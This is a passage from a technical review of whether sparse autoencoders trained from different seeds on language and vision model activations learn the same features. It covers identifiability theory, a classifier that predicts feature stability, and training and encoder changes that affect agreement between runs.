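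Another language model, GPT-5, could usually tell stable features from unstable ones by their explanations. After seeing 100 labelled explanations, it classified 88 of 100 new ones correctly. Half of the test features were stable, but in the whole dictionary stable features outnumber unstable ones by about five to one. If GPT-5's error rate were the same for both kinds, about 40% of the features it labelled unstable in the whole dictionary would actually be stable. The explanations are therefore useful for describing the two groups but not very reliable for filtering out individual features.

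It is unclear why features for word fragments vary so much. Text contains too many fragments for an SAE to have a latent for each one, so different runs might keep different fragments or group them differently, as the latent for "wa", "por" and "po" suggests. This would fit Song and colleagues' account of limited capacity, but neither study tests it on real fragments.

There is no comparable result for vision models. Li tried to name features by the type of object they responded to, then check whether the names stayed the same across seeds. The comparison was impossible because more than nine in ten features had no single object category that accounted for enough of their activity to name them.

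### Clear features that appear in only one run

Paulo and Belrose found evidence that a feature missing from other runs isn't necessarily trivial. They generated explanations for all the latents in two of their SAEs and tested each explanation on 100 passages that activated the latent and 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Latents that appeared in more runs had higher scores on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also had high scores.

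The table shows three latents from one run with their closest matches in another:

| Cosine similarity | Latent in the first run | Score | Match in the second run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations | 0.87 | Characters inside longer words, often not in English | 0.56 |
| 0.27 | Articles and other common words in legal language | 0.91 | Punctuation or short words that join clauses | 0.46 |
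| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions in legal citations | 0.85 | Punctuation marks | 0.49 |

All three latents from the first run score higher than at least three quarters of the latents in these SAEs, so they have clear explanations even though they lack a good match. Paulo and Belrose chose pairs with a high score in the first run and a low one in the second, so the examples show that such latents exist but not how common they are.

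The second SAE may also represent some of the same information differently. All three examples come from legal text, which the first SAE may have divided more finely. The second could then cover the same material with several less specific latents, and comparing single latents would miss this. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs lie in similar low-dimensional subspaces, which makes this more plausible.

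A high score doesn't prove that a network has learned the feature, either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares SAEs trained on normal language models with SAEs trained on models with randomised weights. The explanations sometimes had similar scores, even though randomised weights contain nothing learned. Latents from the randomised models tended to be active on only one or a few specific tokens, which made them easy to describe and predict. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of learning for latents that respond to a particular word or fragment. Such a simple pattern is a less convincing explanation for the score of the country-name latent in the table, because that latent appears to respond to the names only in court citations.

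Keeping only the features that reappear could discard some clear ones. Song and colleagues warn that consistency scores may favour frequent patterns over rare but important ones, such as features for languages with little text.

### Predicting stability from a single run

Training many SAEs to find out which features reappear takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues tried to predict this from one run, using a classifier with six easily computed statistics. They used their three Pythia-70m SAEs with k = 64 and compared the stable features with unstable ones, which had no match in either of the other runs. They excluded features with a match in only one other run, as well as latents that were active fewer than 100 times on 1.31 million test tokens. Excluding the intermediate features makes the task easier, but excluding the rarest latents means the classifier can't succeed just by detecting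 dead ones.

A logistic regression then ranked the features by how likely they were to be stable, using a weighted sum of the statistics. The ranking's AUROC is the chance that it places a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC was 0.869 with all six statistics and 0.610 with frequency alone.

| Statistic | Score alone | Loss if left out |
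|---|---|---|
| Crowding: average cosine with the ten nearest directions in the same dictionary | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Increase in reconstruction error when the latent is removed, on tokens where it is active | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Average strength when active | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of the encoder row | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder offset | 0.545 | 0.004 |

Frequency adds nothing once the other five statistics are known. On GPT-2, frequency alone scored 0.49, no better than guessing, even though Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable GPT-2 features were active more than twice as often on average. Both results can be right, because a few very common features can raise an average without improving the ranking much. The classifier can also use frequency in only one direction, so it would miss a relationship that rises and falls, like the one Paulo and Belrose describe.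 Removing the rarest latents weakens the effect of frequency too.

The second row of the table measures a latent's contribution only where it is active, which helps with the problem of averaging over all tokens. If stable features contribute more by this measure, as the stronger activations in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs suggest, then rarity isn't the only reason unstable features seem unimportant. But this statistic measures reconstruction error, not how much the features affect the network's predictions.

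Crowding was the best single predictor of whether a feature would reappear, and features in crowded regions were more likely to do so. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought that every run would have to find an isolated direction but would have more freedom to choose between similar directions in a crowded region.

This could have been a side effect of the matching rule. A feature counts as matched if it has a cosine of at least 0.7 with any direction in the other dictionary, and such a direction may be easier to find in a crowded region even if it represents something else. To test whether density alone could produce the result, Lim and colleagues used their randomly rotated dictionaries. No latent in these had a match at 0.7, so they labelled the closest matches as stable, keeping the proportion of stable features the same. Crowding predicted these labels no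 better than chance, with a score of 0.501.

Because the rotation also moves the crowded regions, it doesn't rule out false matches where both dictionaries are crowded in the same places. A feature there could still match a neighbour of its true counterpart. To test for this, Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents were active on the same tokens. The typical correlation was 0.95 for the most crowded tenth of stable features and 0.87 for the most isolated tenth, so the matches were better in crowded regions. Requiring a correlation of at least 0.5 with the match in both other runs left the classifier's score almost unchanged, at 0.872. These checks make it unlikely that false matches explain the result.

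Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run needs to represent in detail, while isolated features may arise by chance from the starting weights. A simpler possibility is that some isolated latents have not learned much. Random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a latent that has barely moved from its random start would be both isolated and different in every run. Measuring how far each latent moved during training would help test this.

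The result also holds with five seeds instead of three. In runs with half as much training, crowding alone scored 0.857 with all five seeds and 0.812 with only three of them. The full classifier also works on other models without new labels. After training on Pythia-70m, it scored about 0.85 on Pythia-160M and 0.82 on Pythia-410m, within about 0.01 of classifiers trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2, it scored 0.77 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's typical values, compared with 0.82 for a classifier trained on GPT-2. Without rescaling, it scored 0.41, worse than guessing, because one statistic varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 and dominated the ranking.

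The classifier transfers less well between stages of training. When Lim and colleagues trained it on SAEs that had seen 50 million tokens and tested it on SAEs that had seen a billion, it scored at most 0.70. They also tested it only on TopK SAEs, at one layer of each model. Even when trained and tested on the same Pythia-70m SAEs after a billion tokens, it ranks the unstable feature above the stable one in about 13% of pairs. It could help researchers choose which features to study first, but they would still have to train more SAEs to find out whether a particular feature reappears.

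## Under what conditions would the features be unique?

Two runs would always learn the same features if only one dictionary could explain the activations and training always found it. A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, apart from the order, sign and scale of its directions. Researchers in signal processing worked out conditions for identifiability before anyone trained SAEs on language models, and several recent studies try to extend them to SAEs.

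### How sparsity can single out one dictionary

Reconstructing the data isn't enough to make the features unique. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can be combined to produce every point in it, so the points don't determine which pair was used. With three directions in the plane, each point also has infinitely many codes.

Sparsity helps make the features unique because it limits where the activations can lie. Suppose each activation uses only one of three directions in a plane. The activations then lie on three lines through the origin, and a plot would show the directions. To reproduce these activations, any other dictionary with three directions, one active at a time, would need its directions to lie along the same lines.

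When two features are active, the activation lies in the plane spanned by their directions. Many pairs of directions span the same plane, so one plane isn't enough to identify the two features. But if feature A sometimes occurs with B and sometimes with C, the data contain two planes, which intersect along A's direction. Features therefore become identifiable when they occur in different combinations. If A and B occurred only with each other, no amount of data would separate them.

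### The spark condition

This argument fails if different sets of directions can produce the same activation. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, rule this out with the spark condition. A dictionary D satisfies it at sparsity k if, for any two codes z and z′ with at most k non-zero entries each,

Dz = Dz′ implies z = z′

Two such codes together use at most 2k directions, so the condition means that no direction in any set of up to 2k is a weighted sum of the others.

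Take three unit vectors in a plane, at 0°, 60° and 120°:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, 0.87)

With k = 1, every code is unique because no two of the vectors are parallel. With k = 2, the condition fails because a₁ + a₃ = a₂. An activation equal to a₂ could come from feature 2 alone or from features 1 and 3 together, and the activation doesn't determine which.

A large dictionary can satisfy the condition only if the space has at least 2k dimensions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every dictionary satisfies it when the space has that many. Lim and colleagues studied 512-dimensional activations, where the condition can hold only up to k = 256. At that value, their share of stable features fell to 3%.

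A related rule applies when the dictionary is already known. According to Hillar and Sommer, sparse codes can then be found if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times k ln(n/k), where n is the number of directions. For Lim and colleagues' 8,192 latents, k ln(n/k) is 311 at k = 64, 532 at k = 128 and 887 at k = 256. Because the constant is unspecified, the rule gives no exact limit for 512 dimensions, but it suggests that k = 256 is much less favourable than k = 64.

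In practice, a dictionary that nearly breaks the condition can be as ambiguous as one that does break it. Suppose a₂ pointed slightly out of the plane, so that a₁ + a₃ missed a₂ by 1%. The codes would then be unique in principle, but the two explanations would produce activations only 1% apart, and an SAE with 10% reconstruction error couldn't distinguish them. Checking the exact condition is also impractical for large dictionaries because the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

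A dictionary can also be unique without meeting the condition. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with five perpendicular directions, e₁ to e₅, and a sixth equal to e₁ + e₃ + e₅. Subtracting e₁ from the sixth gives the same result as adding e₃ and e₅, so the condition fails at k = 2. But if the six directions are arranged in order around a circle and only neighbours ever occur together, then e₃ and e₅ never form a pair, and the data still determine the dictionary. Uniqueness therefore depends on which features occur together as well as on the angles between them.

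### How much data the theorems need

Hillar and Sommer proved that enough sparse data determine the dictionary. For any n and k, they construct k·C(n, k)² sparse codes, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions out of n. If a dictionary that satisfies the spark condition turns these codes into activations, then any other dictionary of n directions that reproduces each activation exactly using at most k directions is the same up to order and scale.

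The proof gives each possible set of k directions its own k·C(n, k) codes. Suppose a second dictionary explains the same activations. It also has only C(n, k) sets of k directions, so at least k of the activations from any one original set must share a set in the second dictionary. By construction, these k activations span the whole k-dimensional space of the original set, so the new set must span that space too. Once every such space in one dictionary has a match in the other, the intersections of these spaces determine the individual directions, as with the two planes above.

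The required number of samples grows extremely fast. The table compares this result with two later or less demanding versions, for a small artificial dictionary and for one the size of a typical SAE:

| Sufficient number of samples | n = 16, k = 3 | n = 16,384, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, constructed codes: k·C(n, k)² | 940,800 | about 10³⁶³ |
| Hillar and Sommer, random codes, 95% certainty: (k + 1)·C(n, k)/0.05 | 44,800 | about 10¹⁸⁴ |
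| Garfinkle and Hillar, constructed codes: n(k − 1)·C(n, k) + n | 17,936 | about 10¹⁸⁷ |

The small case matches an experiment by Song and colleagues, whose TopK SAEs recovered 16 artificial features from 50,000 samples with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. So 940,800 samples are sufficient but not necessary. The random version needs fewer than 50,000 samples, but it assumes strengths are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the experiment drew them from a bell curve.

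For the large case, all three numbers of samples are far too large to be practical. For comparison, Gerasimov and colleagues trained their SAEs on a billion (10⁹) tokens. Most of the excess comes from the counting step in the proof, which has to allow for a second dictionary that scatters the samples from one set across all of its own sets. A real SAE probably uses similar latents for similar activations, so a much smaller number of samples might be enough, but none of these theorems shows how many.

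Some real data seem to favour particular dictionaries. Garfinkle and Hillar note that different algorithms, trained on different collections of natural images, learn similar directions that look like small striped patches. Hillar and Sommer describe a test in which researchers compressed image patches to half their size with random weighted sums before learning a dictionary. The learned directions looked random, but correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the stripes.

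### Applying the theorem to TopK SAEs

Song and colleagues use the theorem to argue that two TopK SAEs trained on the same data must learn the same dictionary under three conditions. Each code must have k active latents, which the TopK rule ensures. The SAEs must reconstruct the activations almost perfectly, and the data must include activations from a set of codes like the one in the theorem. Finally, if the decoder turns a k-sparse code into an activation, the encoder must be able to turn that activation back into the same code:

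E(Dz) ≈ z

If this holds exactly, the spark condition follows. When Dz = Dz′, the encoder receives the same input and returns the same code, so z = z′. This is a stronger requirement than in the original theorem, where Hillar and Sommer need the spark condition only for the dictionary that generated the data.

Researchers can measure reconstruction error and how well the encoder recovers codes, but they can't check whether the data include the right codes, because the true codes are unknown. Song and colleagues therefore treat high agreement on real activations as evidence of approximate consistency, not as proof that the features are identifiable. In *Position*, an earlier version of the paper, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) wrote more confidently that TopK training directly optimises for the theorem's prerequisites and that this explains why TopK SAEs can be consistent. The later wording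 is more accurate, because no training objective can add missing combinations of features to the data.

### When the dictionary has the wrong size

The theorem compares dictionaries of the same size, but nobody knows how many features a real layer has. Song and colleagues tested what happens when the size is wrong, using artificial data in which all features were equally common:

| True features | Latents | Cosine with true features | Cosine between runs |
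|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | similar |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the second row, as described earlier, each run matches the truth well but the runs differ from each other. Agreement with the truth counts only the best 80 of the 160 latents, because there are only 80 true features to pair them with. If the errors in these 80 latents are unrelated between runs, their cosine between two runs should be about 0.95² ≈ 0.90. For all 160 to average 0.77, the other 80 must then average about 0.64. These surplus latents are therefore probably much less repeatable than the ones that found the true features, and account for most of the disagreement.

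Garfinkle and Hillar extend the uniqueness theorem to dictionaries larger than the true size. Even with the most favourable pattern of co-occurrence, each extra latent lowers the guaranteed number of recovered features by one, so at twice the true size no features are guaranteed. The artificial SAEs still recovered nearly all 80 features, so recovery can go well beyond the guarantee.

Both scores fall when there are too few latents. All 800 features were equally common, so the data gave no basis for learning one set of 80 rather than another.

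The same SAE can have both problems if common features get more latents than they need and rare ones get too few. Song and colleagues simulated 400,000 features of very unequal frequency and trained SAEs with only 1,000 latents on them. Latents that were active more often agreed more closely between runs, as they did in their language-model SAEs.

### Unique codes as well as unique directions

Nelson and colleagues proved that even a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. Their counterexample has four directions in one plane, two of them perpendicular and the other two between those. Either pair can produce any point in the plane, so two encoders can reconstruct equally well using different latents.

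The example is artificial because it needs negative strengths for some inputs, which TopK SAEs don't normally allow, and confines the whole dictionary to k dimensions. The theorem therefore establishes that unstable codes are possible, while their measurements show that codes differ in practice. They also replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that adds one direction at a time to reduce the remaining error. This lowered the overlap of active latents between runs from 0.40 to 0.35 on Pythia-160M and from 0.52 to 0.32 on DINOv2. The encoder is thus not obviously the cause of the differences, although orthogonal matching pursuit doesn't always find the best code either.

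Nelson and colleagues also prove a positive result. Two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both meet these main conditions:

- Combining the active latents from any two inputs gives a set of directions that are not too close to being dependent. For any code z on such a set, ‖Dz‖² must lie between (1 − δ)‖z‖² and (1 + δ)‖z‖², for some δ below 1.
- For each latent, there are two inputs on which it is the only active latent in common.
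- When a given set of k latents is active, their strengths vary in k independent ways.
- The reconstruction error stays below a limit on every input.

The first condition replaces the spark condition and covers only combinations that come from real inputs, so researchers can estimate it from samples. The second is another version of the requirement that features occur alongside different sets of other features. If the reconstruction error goes to zero while everything else stays fixed, the differences between the two SAEs also go to zero.

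Nelson and colleagues had to change the third condition after their paper was accepted, because they found it was too weak while checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The original version required varied strengths among inputs that activate the same latents in one SAE, but the proof also needs such inputs to activate a common set of latents in the other SAE. The new version requires the strengths to fill a region with positive volume, which is enough to fix the proof.

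### Can a dictionary that is too small still find true features?

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* assumes that a true dictionary exists, with M features and at most k active on any input, and examines whether a different dictionary could represent the same activations more economically. The main requirement is that every set of k features can occur together, with enough variety in their strengths. Both dictionaries must also satisfy a stronger form of the spark condition, under which no combination of up to 2k directions comes close to cancelling out.

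Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can represent everything exactly with fewer than k active features. A dictionary with fewer directions must sometimes use at least 2k active features. Peng and colleagues illustrate how a smaller vocabulary can lead to longer descriptions with a person who always sees a tree beside a pavement and invents one word for both. To describe a tree on its own, that person would need a second word meaning "without the pavement".

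They also prove that, for almost every choice of true directions, a dictionary smaller by a fraction q needs at least 1 + (d − 1)q active features on some input, where d is the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% fewer directions would need at least 78 active features on some input. But this holds only if the smaller dictionary reconstructs everything exactly, and an actual SAE can use fewer latents by accepting some error.

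Their recovery principle covers this more realistic case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(n) be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the n most common. An SAE with n latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(n)

The constant C depends on how accurate the recovery must be, but not on the dictionary's size. So a feature has to be common compared with all the features that don't fit, taken together. The proof first shows that the SAE must reproduce the spaces that contain common combinations of features, and then intersects those spaces to isolate single features.

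The principle also needs several conditions on the data and the SAE. Every input must have exactly k active features, and the SAE must use the same k. No feature may always appear with the same other feature. The SAE's loss must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss.

The guarantee is weak when many features are rare. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i². T(n) is then roughly proportional to 1/n, so even with C = 1 the principle covers only about √n features, or 128 for an SAE with 16,384 latents and 362 for one with 131,072. If frequencies are instead proportional to 1/i and there are ten times as many features as latents, T(n) is larger than the frequency of the most common feature, so the principle guarantees nothing unless C is below 1.

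Peng and colleagues call the guarantee fairly weak, and their simulated SAEs recovered far more features than it ensures. The principle predicts that some features persist in larger dictionaries, but not a share as high as the roughly 70% they found in embedding models, so that result supports the general picture more than the specific bound.

Their last theorem allows one feature to imply another, as "dog" implies "pet". In this case the directions themselves are no longer unique. If a parent feature with strength p and direction a is always active when its child is, and the child has strength c and direction b, then for any λ ≥ 0

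pa + cb = (p + λc)a + c(b − λa)

Both sides have the same features active on the same inputs, but the child's direction has changed. If a and b are perpendicular, λ = 1 gives a child direction with a cosine of 0.71 to the original, and λ = 2 gives 0.45. A cutoff of 0.7 would treat the second as a different feature, even though it is active on the same inputs. The theorem therefore guarantees only that a large enough SAE recovers which inputs common parents and children are active on, not their directions. This freedom could cause some of the disagreement in direction between real runs. Comparing which inputs the latents are active on would reveal it.

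### Which assumptions real activations break

Reconstruction error is the clearest problem. The TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 left 11% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error was about a third (√0.11) as large as the variation in the activations. The theorem from Nelson and colleagues allows an error of only about 0.007 for k = 40 and activations of length 1, even with perpendicular directions and the most varied strengths possible. Their own TopK SAE on Pythia-160M had a typical error of about 0.41, dozens of times too large. So although the theorem shows what would make SAEs agree, it can't explain the agreement that researchers observe today.

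Some real features also never occur together, and others always do. A word can't start with both "a" and "b", and "short" always starts with "s". This breaks the requirement in Peng and colleagues' first theorem that every set of k features can occur together. No finite collection of inputs could satisfy a strict reading of that theorem, because it needs infinitely many different codes for each set. The requirement that, for each latent, some pair of inputs shares only that latent is much easier to meet, but latents active on only a handful of inputs might still fail it.

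The number of active features probably varies too. A comma in a simple sentence may need fewer features than a technical term in a legal citation, yet a TopK SAE uses the same k for both. When k is larger than an input needs, the SAE has to activate extra features, and the theorems that assume exactly k features don't cover that case. There is also no sign that current dictionaries are the right size, since larger SAEs keep finding features that smaller ones missed.

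It is less clear whether trained dictionaries keep their directions far enough apart. Nelson and colleagues measured the average squared deviation from perpendicularity in sets of 80 directions that tend to be active together. It was 0.18 for Pythia-160M, compared with about 0.10 for random directions in the same number of dimensions. Their theorem requires the largest deviation to stay below 1, and it is already about 0.75 for random directions. Trained dictionaries deviate more on average, so some sets may exceed the limit.

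The nearly opposite directions in trained dictionaries are another problem. Hillar and Sommer's theorem allows negative strengths, so a positive amount of one direction equals a negative amount of its exact opposite, and such a pair breaks the spark condition even at k = 1. SAEs with only positive strengths avoid this ambiguity, but the theorem doesn't apply directly to their dictionaries.

Finally, uniqueness is a property of the best solutions, and training may stop at a worse one. Peng and colleagues assume a loss close enough to the optimum, while the other theorems assume a sufficiently accurate reconstruction. None of them shows that ordinary training from random initial weights will meet either condition.

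## How much of the disagreement comes from the training method?

If runs disagree because training fails to find the one correct decomposition, better training should remove the disagreement. Runs should agree more with longer training, a more accurate encoder, and a k closer to the right value. Agreement and reconstruction should also improve together, because all runs would be getting closer to the same solution.

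### Longer training

An SAE's reconstruction can stop improving long before its features stop changing. In the small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, Liu found that reconstruction error levelled off within 20 passes through the data. At that point, dictionaries trained from different seeds were no more alike than random ones, but their agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. A researcher who stopped training when the error levelled off would have concluded that the features arose by chance.

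Too little training can also make agreement seem to depend on the dictionary's size. On Pythia-410M, Liu compared dictionaries with 1.3 to 10 times as many latents as the activations' effective number of dimensions. With enough training, agreement between seeds reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value at every size, although it had earlier seemed to depend on this ratio. In 1,024 dimensions, that is a cosine of about 0.6 at most, so dictionaries trained from different seeds still disagreed after longer training.

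When Lim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70m with k = 64, the share of stable features rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion, counting only features they could label as clearly stable or clearly unstable. With k = 256, the share stayed near zero throughout, so longer training didn't make up for a poor choice of k.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of features fell to 10% after a billion tokens and then levelled off at about 8%, so the last nine billion tokens removed only about a fifth of the remaining unstable features. The stable share kept growing slowly, which suggests that the extra training mainly helped features that were already reappearing in some runs.

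This plateau is the best evidence that longer training alone won't bring full agreement. But it comes from TopK SAEs trained on one layer of one model. ReLU SAEs at the same layer had almost no unstable features, so the 8% doesn't reflect a fixed amount of ambiguity in GPT-2's activations.

### More data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-2B. A latent has the "same partner" if it is matched to the same latent in the 500-million-token SAE by encoder and by decoder. It is "shared" if both cosines are also above 0.7. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens.

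| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

SAEs trained on 25 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those trained on 500 million, but only 17% of the BatchTopK latents were shared. This is the same gap that Liu found, in a much larger model.

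The percentages don't measure agreement between seeds, and the runs may have started from the same initial weights. Ghosh and colleagues give three matched pairs as examples, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). With 16,384 or more latents, this would be extremely unlikely if the initial weights differed. A shared start would explain why most latents have a consistent partner after only 5 million tokens, and it would mean that independent runs agree less than the table suggests.

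The number of training steps may also have varied with the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues describe it as fixed, but they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048, which allows about 2,400 steps on 5 million tokens and 244,000 on 500 million. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more training steps rather than more varied data.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grow, an SAE trained on a random part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same features. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique, and more data can't guarantee either condition.

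### A badly chosen k

*Sparse but Wrong*, a 2025 paper by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, reports that the features an SAE learns are highly sensitive to the number of active latents (k), as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* notes. But no value of k tried so far has removed the disagreement on real activations. Even at the lowest k that Gerasimov and colleagues tried, 5% of features remained unstable. Tokens probably need different numbers of features, so setting k correctly for each token might help more than any single value has.

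### What the encoder gets wrong

An ordinary encoder computes the strength of every latent in one step, without accounting for what the other latents already reconstruct. Suppose two decoder directions, a and b, have a cosine of 0.6, and an activation consists of a alone. If b's encoder row points along b, the encoder gives b a strength of 0.6 even though b is absent. Training can reduce this error by turning b's row away from a. But with thousands of overlapping directions in a few hundred dimensions, no single set of rows can cancel the interference for every combination of features. Older sparse coding algorithms work in several steps, correcting their first estimate based on the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct.

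*Beyond SAEs* measures how much error the one-step encoder introduces, using artificial data with 3,072 features in 768 dimensions, about 60 of them active at a time. A TopK SAE recovered the features' directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98, but the strengths of its latents had a correlation of only 0.86 with the true strengths. Optimising the strengths separately for each input, with the dictionary unchanged, raised the correlation to 0.95 and the explained variance from 0.81 to 0.92.

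However, better codes don't help when the dictionary is bad. With 12,288 true features, the TopK SAE's directions had an average cosine of 0.18 with the true ones, which is close to chance, and optimising the codes didn't improve the correlation. Poor codes during training may have caused the bad dictionary, because each update to a decoder direction depends on how strongly the encoder activates it.

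The simplest repair ties each encoder row to its decoder direction. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, observed that the dot product of the two is near 1 for many latents in ordinary SAEs and near 0 for many others. A value of 1 is what accurate reconstruction needs in the simplest case. If one latent with row e and direction d reconstructs x alone, then

x = (e · x)d

so x is a multiple of d, and substituting that multiple gives e · d = 1. Brzozowski and Chung enforce this for every latent by training a free vector a and computing the row from it:

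e = a + ((1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²) d

The row can still vary in every direction perpendicular to d, which lets the encoder compensate for interference.

On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this change nearly eliminated dead latents and improved reconstruction. It also made ReLU and TopK SAEs agree more across seeds on Gemma-2-2B, and it added no setting to tune. Agreement and reconstruction improved together, which we would expect if part of the disagreement comes from imperfect training. Some of the gain in agreement may come from having fewer dead latents, since dead latents lower an average taken over the whole dictionary.

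### A richer encoder

Nelson and colleagues make three changes to the TopK SAE. First, they allow negative strengths and keep the k largest in absolute value, so that a direction and its opposite need only one latent. They then add a penalty on overlap between the directions of latents that tend to be active together. Finally, they replace the one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times:

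z⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(Sz⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W(x − b))

Here z⁽⁰⁾ is zero, W is the usual encoder matrix, and b is a bias. The extra matrix S lets each latent's activation at one step raise or lower the other latents' activations at the next. Nelson and colleagues call the SAE with the first two changes "identifiable", and their full version adds the multistep encoder.

The table shows the average cosine of matched directions between seeds, followed by the overlap of active latents. Each row adds a change to the one above it.

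| Version | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.52 |
| With negative strengths | 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.52 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.59 |
| With multistep encoder | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.36 |

On the artificial data, the full version nearly solves the problem. The first improvement helped partly because it made the SAE match the data better. The artificial features had both positive and negative strengths, and a TopK SAE with only positive strengths needs two latents for each such feature, but these SAEs had only one. The multistep encoder's gain is harder to attribute to this match, since it raised the overlap of active latents from 0.49 to 0.997. When the true directions came in clusters, which made them harder to tell apart, it still reached a cosine of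 0.93 and an overlap of 0.87.

On real activations, the same encoder produced slightly lower agreement between runs than the ordinary TopK SAE, although it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions. Its error was 0.148 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.166 for TopK, and 0.191 on DINOv2, compared with 0.217. This counts against the view that disagreement is only a training error, because agreement fell even as reconstruction improved.

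Nelson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to optimisation. The encoder can evidently represent good codes, so they argue that training on real activations must reach different solutions for different seeds. That is plausible, and Liu's result suggests one way it could happen. With 4,096 latents, S can hold up to 16.8 million numbers, compared with 6.3 million in the rest of the SAE's rows and directions. Nelson and colleagues trained all versions for the same number of steps, so the full version may have reached a low error well before its features stopped changing.

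But the result fits the other explanation just as well. If real activations allow several good decompositions, a more flexible encoder could reach more of them. Much longer training would help distinguish the two explanations, and so would comparing the runs with the lowest error, which should agree most with each other if there is a single best solution.

### Sparse coding in place of the encoder

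*Beyond SAEs* removes the encoder in a method called Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL). For each input, an iterative algorithm looks for the non-negative code that minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activity. The method then re-estimates the strengths of the active latents without the penalty, which corrects the shrinkage described earlier for ReLU SAEs. It holds these codes fixed while it updates the dictionary, adding a penalty when two latents active on the same input have very similar directions.

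ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including those where ordinary SAEs failed. On activations from CLIP (a model that relates images to text), DINOv2, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.84 between seeds, and the strengths of matched latents had an average correlation of 0.78. These scores are 18% and 36% higher than the averages for six types of SAE. The best SAE type on each measure trailed ConSDL by only 1.9% on directions but 13% on strengths, so ConSDL's main advantage is in making the strengths more consistent.

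The method takes more compute than an SAE, and the tests cover small models with at most 12,288 latents. Removing parts of the method also exposed a weakness in the usual scores. On CLIP, without the similarity penalty, the cosine similarity between seeds rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were near-duplicates of others, compared with only one in the full method. Redundancy raises the score because, if two dictionaries each contain many copies of the same direction, all the copies can match each other.

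Better codes raised agreement in the ConSDL experiment but lowered it in Nelson and colleagues' experiment, even though both used Pythia-160M. One likely reason is that the studies used different layers and sparsity rules. Another is that Nelson and colleagues' encoder is a large set of learned weights that start at random values. In ConSDL, finding a code for a fixed dictionary is a convex problem, which has no false minima, so the seed affects the code only through the dictionary.

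In both studies, methods that come close to perfect agreement on artificial data still leave a good deal of disagreement on real activations. *Beyond SAEs* suggests that real activations may have more features than the artificial data, more unequal feature frequencies, or concepts that don't correspond to single directions. Poor encoders therefore account for some of the disagreement, but we can't tell from the artificial results how much of the rest better optimisation would remove.

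### Ordering the latents

The latents of an ordinary SAE are interchangeable, and the remaining methods add information that makes some solutions preferable to others. One way is to give the latents an order of importance. Matryoshka SAEs, a 2025 design, do this roughly, by requiring a few nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activation on their own. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend the idea to individual latents. If x̂₍ℓ₎ is the reconstruction from only the first ℓ latents, the loss is a weighted average over all values of ℓ:

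loss = Σ p(ℓ) ‖x − x̂₍ℓ₎‖²

The first latents contribute to every term of the loss, so training tends to place the most useful features first. The idea comes from autoencoders without sparsity, which determine only the space that the main principal components span. Any set of directions spanning that space works equally well. Using an ordered loss and keeping the directions perpendicular identifies the individual components.

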